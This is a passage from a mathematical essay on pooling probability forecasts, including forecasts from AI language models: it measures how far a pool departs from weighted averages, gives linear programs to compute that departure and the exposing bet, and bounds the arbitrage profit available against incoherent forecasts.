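1. **Write the distance as a maximum over bets.** For a fixed linear pool L, the pooled price of a bet exceeds its expected payoff under L by f·T − f·L = Σ fⱼ(Tⱼ − Lⱼ). This gap is largest when the bet pays 1 in every outcome where T is above L and −1 in every outcome where T is below L. It then equals Σ |Tⱼ − Lⱼ|, the summed absolute difference.

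2. **Minimize over the weights.** The departure is the distance to the nearest linear pool, so

   ε = min over w of max over f of [f·T − f·L(w)].

This resembles a game in which the operator picks weights to defend the pooled assessment, and the opponent sees the weights and then picks the bet that causes the largest loss.

3. **Swap the order.** The expression is linear in the bet for fixed weights, and linear in the weights for a fixed bet. The allowed bets and the allowed weights both form closed, bounded, convex sets. The minimax theorem says that under these conditions the order of the choices makes no difference, so

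   ε = max over f of min over w of [f·T − f·L(w)].

4. **Reduce the weights to one member.** Once the bet is fixed, f·L(w) is a weighted average of the members' expected payoffs f·Pᵢ. The highest value it can reach is the largest f·Pᵢ, with all the weight on that member. Therefore

   ε = max over f of [f·T − maxᵢ f·Pᵢ].

The last formula means that some single bet has an expected loss of at least ε under every member's forecast, and that no bet within the cap has an expected loss greater than ε under all of them.

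Only the third step uses a substantial theorem. One direction is easy, because an opponent who must choose a bet before seeing the weights can't do better than one who chooses afterwards. The other direction needs a single bet that works against every choice of weights, and we get that bet from a separating hyperplane.

Suppose ε is positive. The lists of prices, coherent or not, whose distance from T is less than ε form a convex set that contains no linear pool. A hyperplane therefore separates this set from the linear pools, which means that some bet f satisfies f·L ≤ f·p for every linear pool L and every list p in the set. We can scale f so that its largest payoff in absolute value is 1. Starting from T, shifting the price of the outcome with that payoff by almost ε, in the direction that makes the bet cheaper, lowers the bet's price to almost f·T − ε and keeps the list in the set. Since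 the shift can be arbitrarily close to ε, f·L is at most f·T − ε for every linear pool L. Pettigrew's argument separates the linear pools from T alone, whereas separating them from everything within ε of T also gives the size of the loss.

Nascimento's general theorem compares two panels. A capped bet may be worth more under every forecast in the first panel than under every forecast in the second. The largest margin by which any capped bet does this equals the smallest distance between a linear pool of the first panel and a linear pool of the second. If no such bet exists, the two panels have a linear pool in common. The result for a pooled assessment is the case in which the first panel has one member. The theorem also allows infinitely many outcomes and forecasters, under technical conditions.

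### What the cap means in money

Adding the same amount to a bet's payoff in every outcome raises its pooled price and its expected payoff under every forecast by that amount, so the loss stays the same. The bound on the loss therefore depends on the swing between the best and worst payoffs, which the cap limits to 2. For any bet, the unanimous expected loss is at most ε/2 times the swing.

Suppose a firm can spend $140,000 on preparations that will save it $1 million if candidate C wins, and it acts on a pooled assessment of (0.425, 0.425, 0.150). At the pooled probability, the preparations are worth about $150,000, so the firm pays for them. C's probability is 0.1 in both models' forecasts, which makes the preparations worth $100,000 and the expected loss $40,000 under either forecast. The pool's departure is about 0.100, so the most the firm could expect to lose in this way on any decision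 with a $1 million swing is about $50,000. It would reach that limit if the preparations cost exactly what they are worth at the pooled probability.

The limit applies to the operator's combined position, so ten identical decisions have ten times the swing and can lose ten times as much. It is also a worst case, and many decisions stay well below it. For example, a firm that only decides whether to prepare for a win by A cannot be led by this pool into a loss that both models expect, because the pooled probability of 0.425 lies between the two models' probabilities for A.

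### Forecasters in the role of outcomes

In de Finetti's theorem, the coherent prices are weighted averages of what the tickets pay in the possible outcomes. The theorem for pools has the same structure, with forecasters in place of outcomes.

| | De Finetti's theorem | The theorem for pools |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cases | Outcomes | Members |
| Value of a ticket in each case | 1 or 0 | That member's probability for the event |
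| Safe prices | Averages of the outcomes' payoffs | Averages of the members' forecasts |
| Weights in the average | Probabilities of the outcomes | Weights of the members |
| Exploitation | A loss in every outcome | An expected loss under every member's forecast |

An artificial market that settles before the election can illustrate this. Someone draws one of the two models by an unknown method, and each ticket pays the probability that the drawn model gives to that candidate. A ticket on A pays 0.8 or 0.1, so a price of 0.45 makes sense for a trader who thinks the two draws are equally likely. A ticket on C pays 0.1 either way, so anyone who buys it for 0.150 is certain to lose 0.05. In general, a trade that has an expected loss under both models in the real market is certain to lose money in this one.

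The original theorem is a special case of the new one, in which the panel has one forecaster for each outcome, who is certain that it will happen. The linear pools of this panel are exactly the coherent forecasts, and a loss that every member expects is a loss in every outcome. The departure is then the distance from coherence, and by the new theorem it equals the arbitrage profit, which is the largest sure gain available to an opponent with capped stakes. The theorem applies to incoherent prices because its proof doesn't assume that the pooled prices sum to 1. For example, the operator who lost 0.42 had set prices of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.1, which are a total of 0.42 away from the nearest coherent prices.

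Nascimento calls this property stability. Prices that allow only a small arbitrage profit must be close to prices that allow none. *Almost common priors* (Hellman, 2013) applies the same idea to players who have different private information and might not have started from the same beliefs. It defines δ as their distance from having a shared starting point, and shows that it can never be common knowledge that every player expects to gain δ times the largest payoff of a bet. Hellman's players bet with one another, whereas the loser in Nascimento's theorem is a pooled assessment. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) extends the approach from probabilities to utilities, with a weighted sum of individual utilities in place of the linear pool.

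### Finding the departure by hand

Nascimento illustrates the theorem with the example from the first section, in which two members give (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/3, 2/3, 0) and the pooled assessment is one third for each outcome. With weight w on the first member, the linear pool is ((1 + w)/3, (2 − w)/3, 0). It differs from the pooled assessment by w/3, (1 − w)/3 and 1/3 on the three outcomes. These differences sum to 2/3 for any w, so every linear pool is equally far from the pooled assessment.

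The exposing bet is the one from the first section, which pays −1, −1 and 1. Its expected loss under both forecasts is 2/3, which equals the departure.

This agreement confirms both calculations. The distance to any linear pool is an upper limit on the worst unanimous expected loss, and the loss on any capped bet is a lower limit on the departure. If a linear pool and a bet give the same number, that number must be the departure.

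With three candidates, as in the election example, a log-odds pool can mean two things. The operator may average the log odds for each candidate against the other two combined. This gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which become (0.444, 0.444, 0.111) when divided by their total of 0.9. The operator may instead average the log odds of each candidate against each other candidate. This is the logarithmic pool described earlier, which rescales geometric means, and it gives about (0.425, 0.425, 0.150).

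Both results are coherent, so neither permits a sure loss. But both give C a probability above 0.1, its value in both forecasts and therefore in every linear pool. The first method overprices the ticket on C by about 0.011 and underprices the tickets on A and B by the same total, for a departure of about 0.022. The logarithmic pool prices the ticket on C at 0.150, which is 0.050 too high, and the tickets on A and B at a total of 0.850, which is 0.050 too low, so its departure is about 0.100.

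The logarithmic pool raises C's probability because a geometric mean is lower than the average when its inputs differ. The models agree on C but disagree strongly about A and B, so only the geometric means for A and B fall below their averages, and rescaling then gives C a larger share.

Stronger disagreement can make this effect much larger. Suppose the models give (0.99, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0.99, 0.01). The geometric means for A and B are zero, so the logarithmic pool gives C a probability of 1, although both models gave it 0.01. The departure is 1.98, close to the maximum of 2. If each zero becomes 0.001 and each 0.99 becomes 0.989, the pooled probability of C falls to 0.137 and the departure to about 0.254. An operator who uses this rule on AI forecasts therefore needs to know whether the models ever output an exact zero.

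### Staying within the range is not enough

*Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* (Elkin, 2021) includes Boundedness, the requirement that a pool stay within the members' range, among four criteria that appear regularly in the literature on pooling. On a single yes-or-no question, Boundedness is enough to make a pool linear. On a longer list, a pool can satisfy it for each question, but someone who bets on the pooled probabilities can accept bets with an expected loss under every member's forecast.

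Suppose two models forecast whether a blizzard will hit a city and whether a central bank will raise interest rates. Model 1 gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and model 2 gives (0.1, 0.9). The operator regards model 1 as more accurate on weather and model 2 as more accurate on economics, so uses each model for its own subject and gets (0.9, 0.9). Both numbers are within the range of the two models' forecasts, and they are coherent because the events are logically unrelated.

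At these prices, the operator will pay 1.8 for one ticket on each event. The expected payout of the two tickets is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 under either model, whether or not the events are correlated, so the expected loss is 0.8. (Whether the operator should worry about this loss, given the reason for choosing these probabilities, is a matter for a later section.)

Each model's probabilities sum to 1, so the probabilities in every linear pool of these forecasts do too. A pooled probability of 0.9 for both events would require a weight of 1 on model 1 for the blizzard and a weight of 1 on model 2 for the rate rise. A range check treats each question separately, so it can't detect that two questions need different weights.

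Prices of 0.9 and 0.9 imply a probability of at least 0.8 that both events happen, but neither model's forecasts allow more than 0.1. If the pool and both models treat the events as independent, the pooled price of the ticket "both happen" is 0.81 and each model's is 0.09. The departure over the four joint outcomes is then 1.44.

Elkin's condition applies to every event that the operator can construct from the outcomes, including "both happen", so it would rule out this pool. It still isn't sufficient. Suppose two models forecast an election as follows, and a rule returns the probabilities in the last row:

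| | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Pooled assessment | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Every pooled probability is within the range of the two forecasts. The same is true for "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C", since each is 1 minus the probability of the remaining candidate. So no bet on a single event has an expected loss under both forecasts. But a weighted average of the forecasts gives B a probability of 0.5 only if all the weight is on model 2, and gives C a probability of 0.1 only if all the weight is on model 1, so no single pair of weights produces both.

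The nearest linear pool puts a weight of 0.6 on model 1 and gives (0.4, 0.38, 0.22), which is 0.24 from the pooled assessment. The bet that exposes this departure pays −0.2 if A wins, 1 if B wins and −1 if C wins. Its pooled price is 0.32, but its expected payoff under each model is 0.08. The difference of 0.24 equals the departure, as the theorem requires.

The payoff of −0.2 if A wins gives the bet the same expected payoff under both forecasts. If that payoff were 0, the bet's expected payoff would be 0.2 under model 1's forecast and 0.1 under model 2's. The smaller expected loss would then be only 0.2, under model 1's forecast. An opponent who could buy or sell only whole tickets therefore could not make the worst bet.

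### Computing the departure and the bet

With more forecasters or outcomes, a linear program does this work. A linear program minimizes or maximizes a sum subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. Let Pᵢⱼ be member i's probability for outcome j. The first program looks for the nearest linear pool:

- **Choose** the weights w₁, …, wₙ and an allowance zⱼ for each outcome.
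- **Minimize** z₁ + … + z_M.
- **Subject to** −zⱼ ≤ Tⱼ − (w₁P₁ⱼ + … + wₙPₙⱼ) ≤ zⱼ for each outcome, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

Each zⱼ must be at least as large as the gap between the pooled assessment and the linear pool on outcome j. Minimizing the sum of the zⱼ makes each one equal to its gap, so the minimum sum equals the departure.

The second program looks for the worst bet:

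- **Choose** the payoffs f₁, …, f_M and a number t.
- **Maximize** f·T − t.
- **Subject to** f·Pᵢ ≤ t for each member, with every payoff between −1 and 1.

At the optimum here, t equals the highest expected payoff under any member's forecast, so the program maximizes the formula at the end of the proof. The two programs are duals, so they have the same optimal value. Most solvers report the solution to the second program along with the first, as "dual values" or "shadow prices".

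The programs give these results for the three-outcome examples:

| Members' forecasts | Pooled assessment | Departure | Exposing bet | Pooled price of the bet | Highest expected payoff under a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | (−1, −1, 1) | −0.333 | −1.000 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.467 | (−1, −1, 1) | −0.333 | −0.800 |
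| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.425, 0.425, 0.150) | 0.100 | (−1, −1, 1) | −0.700 | −0.800 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.444, 0.444, 0.111) | 0.022 | (−1, −1, 1) | −0.778 | −0.800 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.240 | (−0.2, 1, −1) | 0.320 | 0.080 |

The operator can also use the exposing bet to see which probabilities to change. The payoff on each outcome is the rate at which the departure changes when that outcome's pooled probability rises slightly and the others stay fixed. In the last row, raising B's pooled probability by 0.01 increases the departure by 0.01, while raising A's by 0.01 reduces it by 0.002. The payoff is 1 or −1 on any outcome where the pooled assessment differs from the nearest linear pool. It can lie between those values only where the two agree, as they do on A.

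Every member with a positive weight in the nearest linear pool has an expected loss of exactly ε on the exposing bet, and every member with zero weight has an expected loss of at least ε. If nearly all the weight falls on one model, the pooled assessment is closer to that model's forecast than to a compromise among the members. A departure of zero does not guarantee sensible weights, since copying the worst model in the panel also gives zero.

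The main practical difficulty is the number of outcomes. As *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* points out, a full assessment of m yes-or-no events needs 2ᵐ probabilities. Twenty unrelated questions have 1,048,576 joint outcomes, but AI forecasters normally give only the twenty separate probabilities. The operator can run the same programs with one row per question instead of one per joint outcome. The result, δ, is the smallest total change in the twenty prices that would make them a linear pool. It is also the worst unanimous expected loss when the stake on each ticket is between −1 and 1.

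A set of such tickets can have a swing as large as m, but Nascimento's theorem caps the swing at 2. Scaling the bets down to fit shows that the departure over the joint outcomes is at least 2δ/m. In the blizzard example, δ is 0.8 and m is 2, so the joint departure is at least 0.8. Under independence, it was 1.44.

A pool can match the average on each separate question, so that δ is zero, and still depart from it on combinations of questions. In the earlier rain-and-heat example, the premise-based pool matched the equal-weight average on each event but treated the events as independent, which made all four joint outcomes equally likely. Over those outcomes the departure is 0.64, and the exposing bet pays 1 if exactly one of the two events happens and −1 otherwise.

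## Other forms of the bound and what each one tests

An auditor needs every probability in the pool and in the members' forecasts to compute a departure with a linear program. Sometimes the auditor has only a record of which options the pool preferred, or cares about one kind of error more than others. Nascimento proves several other conditions that are equivalent or closely related to a small departure. They differ in what the auditor has to check and which errors they reveal.

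### Ranking two options

Nascimento's near-unanimity condition covers cases where every member expects option f to do at least as well as option g. In those cases, the pool can rate f below g by at most ε/2 times the spread of f − g, which is the gap between the highest and lowest values of f − g across the outcomes. A pool satisfies the condition for every pair of options exactly when its departure is at most ε.

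In the earlier example of the firm that prepares for a win by C, not preparing is the better choice under both models' forecasts. Under the logarithmic pool, preparing is better by about $10,000, well within the pool's limit of about $50,000.

The limit follows from the earlier one on a bet's expected loss, because switching from f to g is itself a bet whose swing is the spread of f − g. Conversely, if the departure is greater than ε, some bet violates the condition. One example is the other side of the exposing bet, compared with a safe payment equal to the lowest value any member puts on that side. Every member rates that side at least as high as the payment, but the pool rates it more than ε below the payment.

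The bound depends only on how much the difference between two plans' payoffs varies across outcomes. Each plan might gain or lose $50 million depending on who wins, but if the difference between them varies by only $100,000, a departure of 0.1 can't cost more than $5,000.

An auditor who sees only rankings can use a version of the bound that compares lotteries, provided the pool and all its members value the possible results alike. Suppose every member prefers a risky project to the status quo, and ε is 0.1. The first lottery gives the project with probability 2/(2 + ε), or about 0.952, and otherwise the project's best possible result. The second gives the status quo with the same probability and otherwise the project's worst possible result. A pool within the bound must rate the first lottery at least as high as the second. If it doesn't, its departure is greater than 0.1.

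When ε is zero, near-unanimity becomes the Pareto condition, under which the pool keeps every ranking that all members share. For this case, Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that weighted sums are the only pools that respect unanimity if the probabilities are nonatomic, meaning that any event with positive probability divides into less probable parts. Mongin's 1993 working paper of the same title adds that stronger versions of the Pareto condition determine the signs of the weights. Casanova, Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Joint desirability foundations of social choice and opinion pooling*, argue that rationality requires unanimity because a group that violates it contradicts its own members.

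Nascimento's reason for tolerating small violations is that the panel may have left out a forecaster who would have favored g, and finding out what every relevant forecaster thinks takes effort. This is reasonable for a panel of three language models chosen for convenience, but weaker when the operator can't name a plausible forecast that would support the pool's choice.

The condition assumes that the members supply only probabilities. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin considers an insurer who asks experts to rank policies, so each ranking depends on both the expert's probabilities and the expert's values. Under some technical assumptions, the insurer can then respect unanimity only by copying one expert, and cannot satisfy the strongest Pareto condition unless the experts have the same probabilities or the same values.

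### Choosing from a longer menu

Near-unanimity concerns pairs of options, so a linear pool can satisfy it perfectly while choosing an option that is not the best under any member's forecast, as the earlier menu of two tickets and a certain 0.6 showed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a similar example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The options are a ticket on an event X, a ticket on not-X and a safe payment of 0.4, and the probability of X can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Neither ticket is better than the payment at every probability in that range, so pairwise comparison allows the payment. But the payment is never the best option, because one of the tickets is always worth at least 0.5.

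Adding lotteries to the menu closes this gap. A coin toss between the two tickets is worth 0.5 at any probability of X, which is more than the safe payment. Schervish and colleagues cite a theorem by Peter Walley for menus that include all such mixtures and sets of probabilities that include their own boundary, as the set of linear pools of a finite panel does. Under these conditions, if an option is not best under any probability in the set, some mixture is better than it under every probability in the set.

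No lottery over the other options can be better than a linear pool's choice under every member's forecast, because it would then be better under the pooled forecast too. If the pool departs from the average by ε, such a lottery may exist, but the members can't all expect it to beat the pool's choice by more than ε/2 times the spread of the difference between the two. An auditor who finds that the pool chose something no member ranked first should look for a lottery that every member prefers. If there isn't one, as with the certain 0.6, the pool has only hedged between forecasts that disagree.

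### An outside opinion in the mixture

Nascimento also considers pools of the form

T = (1 − c)L + cR,

where L is a linear pool, R is any other distribution, and c is the share of the pool that comes from R. The form follows Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model in statistics. Genest's rule, described earlier, has a similar outside term, but there the outside distribution is the same for all forecasts. Here the auditor may choose R to fit a single set of forecasts, and looks for the smallest c that works.

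Since R has no negative probabilities, (1 − c)L can't exceed T on any outcome. For the logarithmic pool, the best choice of L is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The pool gives A and B 0.425 each, about 94.4% of what L gives them, so c is at least 0.056. With this c, the scaled linear pool accounts for all the probability on A and B, and the remaining 0.056 is all on C. The logarithmic pool is therefore equivalent to a linear pool that gives a 5.6% weight to a third forecaster who is certain that C will win.

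With more outcomes, linear programming gives the smallest c. The program maximizes the total of non-negative weights on the forecasts, subject to the weighted sum of the forecasts being no more than the pooled probability for each outcome. The smallest c is 1 minus that total.

The departure is at most 2c. Subtracting L from both sides of T = (1 − c)L + cR gives T − L = c(R − L), and the absolute differences between two distributions sum to at most 2. In the example, the differences between R and L sum to 1.8 because L gives C a probability of 0.1. The departure is therefore 1.8 × 0.056, or about 0.100, as before.

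No similar bound holds in the other direction. Suppose a pool rounds small probabilities down to zero and returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its departure is only 0.2, but c is 1, because every linear pool gives C a probability of 0.1 and no positive multiple of 0.1 is less than or equal to zero. So c is the better measure for an auditor who worries that the pool gives too little probability to unlikely outcomes to which every model assigns a non-negligible probability.

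The condition on rankings also differs. If every member expects f to do at least as well as g, a pool with outside share c rates f below g by at most c times f's largest possible shortfall. Nascimento proves that this condition, too, is equivalent to the mixture form. Suppose plan f might earn $980,000 more than plan g and would earn at most $20,000 less. Near-unanimity allows the logarithmic pool to rate f $50,000 below g, which is more than f could actually fall short. The outside-share condition allows a gap of only about $1,100.

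A pool can have a small c even if the operator gave a lot of weight to an outside view. The earlier pool gave half its weight to an outside view that assigned each candidate a probability of one third, but its c is only 0.13 because much of that view resembles an average of the two models.

### Checking events one at a time

The simplest audit checks whether the pooled probability of each event lies within the range of the members' probabilities. Nascimento shows that this is enough when there are finitely many members and all the probabilities are nonatomic. In that case, the departure is at most ε exactly when no event's pooled probability exceeds the highest member's probability for that event by more than ε/2. The threshold is ε/2 rather than ε because a ticket pays 0 or 1, while the bets that define the departure can pay anything from −1 to 1.

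In an election with three candidates, which isn't finely divisible, a pool can pass the check on every event and still have a large departure, as shown earlier. Suppose two models give candidates A, B and C probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and the pooled assessment is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). This pool passes, but its departure is 0.15. The exposing bet pays −0.5 if A wins, 1 if B wins and −1 if C wins.

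Adding two coin tosses fixes the check. Suppose everyone agrees that the coins are fair and independent of the election. Consider the event "B wins, or A wins and both coins land heads". Its pooled probability is 0.4 + 0.5/4 = 0.525, but both models give it 0.45. The excess of 0.075 is half the departure, as the theorem requires.

This event works because its chances if A, B or C wins (0.25, 1 and 0) are the exposing bet's payoffs (−0.5, 1 and −1) rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The general proof replaces the coins with Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which guarantees that for any bet with payoffs between 0 and 1, there is an event whose probability equals the bet's expected payoff, with the same event working for the pool and every member.

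An auditor would usually have to solve the linear program to know which event to check.

Another check compares pairs of events. Mongin's exact condition is that if every member considers one event at least as likely as another, the pooled assessment must rank them the same way. Nascimento relaxes this by allowing the pooled value for the first event to fall below that for the second by up to ε. For nonatomic probabilities, the relaxed condition holds exactly when the pooled assessment is within ε of a weighted sum of the forecasts. The weights are non-negative and can sum to anything between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

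Nascimento knew of no case in which requiring the weights to sum to 1 would make the representation fail. The election pool of one third for each candidate is such a case. Adding a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the election, makes the outcomes finely divisible. Both original election models then give a probability of 0.1 to "C wins" and also to "C loses and the number is below 1/9". The pool gives these events 0.333 and 0.074, a gap of 0.259, which is the largest that any such comparison can produce. Weights of 0.370 on each model leave an error of the same size, but they sum to only 0.741. With weights that sum to 1, the smallest error is the departure, 0.467.

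Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 can add at most another ε to the error, so an auditor who relies on comparisons between events should use twice the largest gap as a bound on the departure.

### Numerical outcomes

Suppose one model is certain that inflation will be 3.0%, another is certain it will be 3.1%, and the operator averages the two figures and reports 3.05% with certainty. The departure is 2, the largest possible, because every linear pool divides its probability between 3.0% and 3.1% and gives none to 3.05%. A bet that pays 1 if inflation is between 3.04% and 3.06% and −1 otherwise is worth 1 under the operator's forecast and −1 under both models.

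The summed difference, called total variation when outcomes are continuous, treats any two distinct numbers as completely different, however close they are. Nascimento gives the example of a pooled assessment that is certain of 0 and a panel whose members are certain of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n. As n grows, the last forecaster's number gets arbitrarily close to the pool's, but the departure remains 2.

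The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. It is also the largest gap in expected payoff over a set of bets, but the set is smaller. Payoffs must lie between −1 and 1 and may change by at most 1 per unit of difference between outcomes, so the opponent can no longer offer a bet that jumps from a full win to a full loss between 3.05% and 3.07%. In Nascimento's example the distance falls to 1/n. In the inflation example it is 0.05 if the unit is one percentage point.

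After this change, the distance from the pooled assessment to the nearest linear pool still equals the worst unanimous expected loss on the bets that remain. A small departure guarantees a small Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, because every bet that counts toward the distance also counts toward the departure, but a small distance doesn't guarantee a small departure.

The result depends on the unit of measurement. If the operator measures inflation in hundredths of a percentage point, the pooled figure is five units from each model's, the narrow bet is allowed again, and the distance returns to 2. Choosing the unit means deciding how abruptly payoffs can change. A firm whose costs rise gradually with inflation can use percentage points, but one whose contract pays only if inflation falls in a narrow band needs total variation. For that contract, the averaged figure is a bad forecast according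 to both models.

### Related theorems about players and markets

The result closest to the pooling theorem is Hellman's earlier one on almost common priors, which limits how much players can all expect to gain by betting with each other. Hellman also shows that the players' distance from a common prior cannot grow as they receive more detailed information. His result is for finitely many states of the world, and Nascimento suspects that methods from the pooling theorem could extend it.

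Even when the distance is zero, the link between shared beliefs and the absence of mutually attractive bets holds only partly if there are infinitely many outcomes, as Hellman (2014) finds in *Countable spaces and common priors*. Players may have no common prior but share an "improper" one, whose weights sum to infinity. In some but not all such cases, there is a bet with bounded payoffs that they would all accept.

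*Quantitative Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* (Acciaio, Backhoff-Veraguas and Pammer, 2022) studies traders who pay ε for each unit of holdings and can rebalance over several dates. An ε-arbitrage is, roughly, a strategy that never loses after this charge and sometimes gains. No ε-arbitrage exists exactly when there is a probability distribution that rules out only what the market model rules out, and under which each date's expected prices are within ε of the previous date's prices.

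The measure of holdings determines the measure of price error, as with the two caps on stakes in the first section. If the charge depends on the sum of the absolute holdings, the price error is the largest difference for any single asset. If the charge depends on the Euclidean length of the vector of holdings, the price error is also a Euclidean distance.

The second choice creates a difficulty that the pooling theorem doesn't have. In an example from Acciaio and colleagues, two assets start at a price of zero. The first always rises by ε, and the second rises by either 0 or 1. A trader who holds k units of the first and one of the second pays a charge of ε√(k² + 1). As k grows, the trader's net loss if the second asset doesn't rise approaches zero, and the net gain if it does approaches 1. No single strategy is free of risk, but no suitable distribution exists either. The theorem for this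 choice therefore has to count a sequence of strategies as an arbitrage when its payoffs approach those of an arbitrage.

Acciaio and colleagues also need a stricter distance than total variation to compare market models, because two models whose prices differ greatly with only a tiny probability can still differ enough to create a large arbitrage in one of them. In contrast, a large error in an outcome's payoff has little effect on a pool's expected losses if the outcome is very unlikely.

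### What remains unproved

Nascimento's conditions apply to one set of forecasts at a time. They show that some weights bring a linear pool close to the pooled assessment, but those weights may change whenever the forecasts do. This matters to an auditor who wants to certify a rule. Suppose model 1 gives an event a probability of 0.9 and model 2 gives it 0.6, and the next day, on an unrelated question, the models swap these probabilities. A rule that always copies the more confident model returns 0.9 on both days. Its departure is zero each day because a linear pool can put all its weight on model 1 the first day and on model 2 the next.

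No single pair of weights fits both days. An opponent who sells the operator both "yes" tickets collects 1.8 for tickets with an expected payout of 1.5 under either model, an expected gain of 0.3. Buying both "no" tickets from the operator adds another 0.3, for a total of 0.6. The earlier proof covers this case because it applies to any list of prices, including one that runs over several days. The distance from the record of pooled prices to the nearest record that one fixed set of weights could have produced is also 0.6. An auditor can therefore test any finite record of forecasts to see whether fixed weights could have produced it.

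A theorem that covered every set of forecasts the members could give would be stronger. Nascimento states that such a theorem holds for the mixture with an outside distribution if the panel is finite and the rule has the marginalization property, never lowers a pooled probability when the members raise theirs, and violates zero preservation by at most ε. Nascimento gives no proof and only conjectures that the result extends to infinite panels. The paper has no bound on the departure itself that holds for all forecasts.

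The measured bound also does not yet cover all the cases that the exact theorem does. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) extends the exact theorem to infinitely many members who may be unable to say which of two events is more likely. The extended theorem has no error term, so it does not bound the loss when a pool of such members respects unanimity only approximately.

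## Pooling forecasts that are themselves incoherent

So far we have assumed that each member's probabilities are coherent, which guarantees that a linear pool cannot suffer a sure loss. Language models often give incoherent probabilities, because an operator usually asks each question in a separate session and nothing forces the answers to be consistent. If one model's probabilities for X and not-X total 1.1 and another's total 0.8, their average may be incoherent too. The profit an opponent can then lock in depends on how incoherent the members are and how far the pooling rule departs from averaging.

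### Arbitrage profit

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a 40% chance on a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance on the candidate winning by at least 5%. The second event can't happen without the first, so it can't be more probable. An opponent can buy half a ticket on the first event from the forecaster for 0.20 and sell the forecaster half a ticket on the second for 0.25. The opponent keeps the difference of 0.05 whatever happens, because the first ticket pays whenever the second does.

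The same idea works for any list of events with known logical links. The events divide the possibilities into outcomes, which are the finest cases that the list can tell apart. The two election events have three outcomes: a win by 5% or more, a win by between 1% and 5%, and anything else. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i is true in outcome j and 0 if it is false. An opponent who stakes bᵢ on event i at price pᵢ gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in outcome j, and a negative stake again stands for selling. Andrews and Sarkar define the arbitrage profit as the largest gain that the opponent can guarantee when the absolute stakes total at most 1. A linear program finds it:

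- **Choose** the stakes b₁, …, bₙ and a guaranteed gain g.
- **Maximize** g.
- **Subject to** b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ) ≥ g for each outcome j, with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The arbitrage profit is also a distance. It is the smallest amount d such that changing each price by at most d can make the whole list coherent. The proof follows the one for the departure, with outcomes in place of members. The minimax theorem again lets us fix a probability distribution over the outcomes before choosing the bets. The best bet then puts the whole stake on the event whose stated price is furthest from its probability under that distribution.

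In one of Andrews and Sarkar's tests, a language model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two total 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability it gave the whole range. An opponent who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of a ticket on the last gains about 0.0111 whatever the stock does. Raising the first two prices by 0.0111 each and lowering the last by the same amount makes them coherent.

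If the opponent can instead stake up to 1 on each event, as in Nascimento's version of the theorem, the profit on these three prices is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.0334.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, describe the set of coherent prices as a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid in a space with one dimension per event. Each corner is a list of zeros and ones showing which events are true in one outcome. Each face corresponds to a constraint that coherent prices must satisfy, such as "a win by 5% is no more probable than a win by 1%". Prices beyond a face violate its constraint, and the opponent can use that constraint to work out which tickets to buy and which to sell.

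Adding events to the list never lowers the arbitrage profit, because the opponent can ignore the new tickets. A model that looks nearly coherent on ten events may therefore look much worse on fifty, so a fair comparison between models requires the same list for each.

The number of outcomes limits the computation, because the program has one constraint for each. Andrews and Sarkar sort each day's return into four ranges, so h days have 4ʰ outcomes. The longest period they test, four days, has 256 outcomes, but ten days would have more than a million. Better software can't remove this difficulty entirely because, as *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* points out, checking coherence is a more general problem than checking whether a set of logical statements can all be true. If every event on a list has a price of 1, the prices are coherent exactly when all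 the events can happen together. Computer scientists know of no method that quickly answers every question of that kind.

Operators can check small groups of linked questions instead, but passing every small check doesn't prove that the whole list is coherent. If three mutually exclusive events each have a price of 0.4, any two of the prices are coherent, but all three total 1.2, which is above the limit of 1.

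### A bound for any pool

We can now combine the two kinds of loss in one inequality. The derivation is original, though Andrews and Sarkar already state the special case of averaging one model's repeated answers.

Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the members' price lists, L their linear pool with weights w₁, …, wₙ, and T the pooled assessment. Write d for the arbitrage profit of a list and |T − L| for the distance between two lists in the matching measure. Then

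d(T) ≤ w₁d(P₁) + … + wₙd(Pₙ) + |T − L|.

The pool's arbitrage profit is at most the members' average arbitrage profit plus the pool's distance from that linear pool.

1. **Average the members' nearest coherent lists.** Let Rᵢ be the coherent list nearest to Pᵢ, and let R be the weighted average of these lists. R is coherent, because an average of distributions is a distribution. The gap between L and R is the weighted average of the gaps between each Pᵢ and Rᵢ, so it is no larger than the weighted average of their sizes. Therefore d(L) ≤ w₁d(P₁) + … + wₙd(Pₙ).

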